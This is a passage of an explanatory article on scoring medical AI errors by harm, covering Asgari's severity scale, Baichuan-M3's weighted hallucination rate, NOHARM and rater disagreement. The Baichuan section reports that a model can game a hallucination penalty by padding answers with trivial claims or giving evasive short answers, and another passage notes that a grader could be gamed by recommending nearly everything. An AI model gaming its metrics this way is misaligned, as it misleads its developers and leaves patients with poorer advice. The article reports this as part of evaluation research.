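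The unit used to count errors also matters when comparing studies. If the 191 hallucinated sentences were spread randomly over the notes, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, so a study could report the same data as a rate of 1.47% per sentence or 35% per note. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 studies in that review analyzed the risk to patients. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) have since adapted an engineering method to analyze this risk. In engineering, the method ranks the ways a system can fail by how critical they are.

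For major errors, Asgari and colleagues added a second step, modeled on safety assessments of medical devices. They rated the possible harm on a five-level scale, based partly on how many patients it could affect. The death of one patient falls on the second-highest level and several deaths on the highest. They then combined this level with the likelihood of the error, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). This lets a rare error that could kill and a common one that causes inconvenience appear on the same chart.

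The likelihood estimates are weak because each version of the software wrote only 25 notes. One series of prompt changes reduced major omissions from 61 to none, but even with none in 25 notes, the true share of notes with a major omission could be as high as 11%. A test this small can't show that an error's likelihood is "very low". The researchers also measured the gains on the same consultations they used to improve the prompts, so the software might do less well on new ones. They worked for Tortus AI, which makes software of this kind.

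*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. But an average can hide a few dangerous errors, so a report should also give the number of errors at each level of severity.

### Baichuan-M3 and the cost of avoiding false claims

Some scores weight claims by the result of a fact-check rather than by harm. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan and measure its answers with a "weighted hallucination rate". As in SAFE, a program checks each claim in an answer by search, but it uses medical sources. A refuted claim counts as 1, an uncertain one as 0.5 and a supported one as 0, and the rate is the total divided by the number of claims.

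These weights reflect the state of the evidence. If the sources refuted the misspelled company name and the tenfold dose, each would count as 1, so both metformin answers would have a rate of 10%.

The Baichuan team also used a score of this kind in training. The simplest approach is to reward good answers and subtract a penalty for the hallucination rate, but the team noted that a model can exploit this by padding its answers with true but trivial statements or by writing short, cautious answers that say little. In their experiment, a plain penalty reduced hallucinations but severely damaged the model's medical reasoning.

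To solve this, they merge claims that say the same thing and give more weight to those central to the answer. They also apply the penalty only once an answer is good by other measures, and increase it gradually. The table shows the result, with weighted rates calculated from the published shares.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
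| Baichuan-M3 without this training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The training nearly halved the share of refuted claims, and the HealthBench score fell by only 1.1 points. Whether this was a good trade depends on what the lost points were for. The new answers may have left out slightly more of what the rubrics reward, and the total scores do not show whether the missing content was background information or urgent warnings.

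Baichuan-M3's lead over GPT-5.2 also depends on how errors are weighted. GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims, so Baichuan-M3 leads only if an uncertain claim counts more than about a ninth as much as a refuted one.

To save time during training, the program reused earlier verdicts for claims with nearly the same meaning. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it could treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. The final evaluation checked claims afresh.

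The three schemes would handle the metformin errors differently.

| | NOHARM | Asgari and colleagues | Baichuan-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled company | Ignored, as it is not an action | Minor | 1 |
| Tenfold dose | Half credit, or severe if listed | Major | 1 |
| Missing kidney warning | Up to severe, if listed | Major, if the doctor gave it | Not counted |

NOHARM's approach, combined with a separate check on doses, is the most useful of the three for choosing a chatbot that gives advice. The major and minor labels suit note-writing software. Baichuan's rate is best treated as a measure of factual accuracy alone.

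### Disagreement about severity

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their severity ratings are subjective and come mainly from specialists at academic hospitals. They report that the physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but the standard for agreement was loose. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 counted as agreement, even though they ranged from mild to severe harm if the action was left out. A stricter and more informative figure is 84%, the share of actions for which the ratings were identical or only one physician differed, by one point.

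Requiring all three physicians to agree that an error is severe protects against one alarmist physician, but it also means some severe errors are rated too low. If each physician independently recognizes a severe error 80% of the time, all three will do so only 51% of the time, and the rest will count as moderate or less.

Harm scores remain subjective when language models replace the physicians. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm, including factual, psychological and economic harm. One of the five had also written the answers. One model's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, averaged about twice the jury's mean, while another's scores for factual harm averaged 0.4 times the mean. The researchers used the median of the five scores, which limits the influence of any one model but not of a bias that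 most of them share.

Subjective ratings are still better than no ratings. Using an unweighted error rate also involves a judgment about severity, because it counts a misspelled company name as equal to a dose ten times too high, which physicians would reject. The best remedy for disagreement among raters is to publish the individual ratings and recalculate the ranking with several sets of weights. If the same systems stay on top, the disagreement matters little for choosing a system.

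### Omissions that depend on strict grading

Wu and colleagues found that their judge model was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. For example, an answer might say to start metformin "after the usual blood tests", which most doctors would take to include a kidney test. If omissions are 80% of severe errors and a quarter of those omissions are actions the answer implied, the true number of severe errors is 20% lower than the published one.

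Many of the missing actions were advice to the patient or plans for follow-up, which models and doctors may not see as part of answering a colleague's question. But excluding whole categories of action, such as counseling, from the grading did not change the ranking much. Strict grading therefore probably inflates the rates for all the systems more than it distorts their ranking.

The benchmark may also be too lenient toward long answers. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who helps lead Doximity's program for checking AI answers, told Lazarus that errors of omission should be "as close to zero as possible". A model could get close to zero omissions by recommending almost everything. In the invented diabetes case, adding ten more tests of uncertain value to Answer 2 would lower its F1 only from 0.98 to 0.93, although ten extra tests would matter to a patient. Wu and colleagues tried penalizing long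 answers, but this hardly changed the ranking, so the models they tested do not seem to have gained much from length. That might change if developers train their models to score well on NOHARM.

### Potential harm and actual harm

NOHARM measures what could happen if a doctor followed an answer as though it were complete. No patient was treated based on these answers, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as real-world rates of harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers leave out a test, and missing that test could lead to severe harm. If the doctors order the test anyway in 60 of those cases, and it would have found something treatable in one in ten of the other 40, four patients are harmed rather than 100.

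The share of errors that doctors catch could also fall over time. Wu and colleagues argue that people check a system less carefully when it is usually right, and an incomplete answer looks like a complete one. People who ask a chatbot directly have no doctor to add what is missing. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so they are weak evidence about emergencies or simple questions from the public.

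Only studies that follow patients can show how much of the potential harm occurs. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that there is little independent evidence on whether general models and specialized clinical tools improve patients' health.
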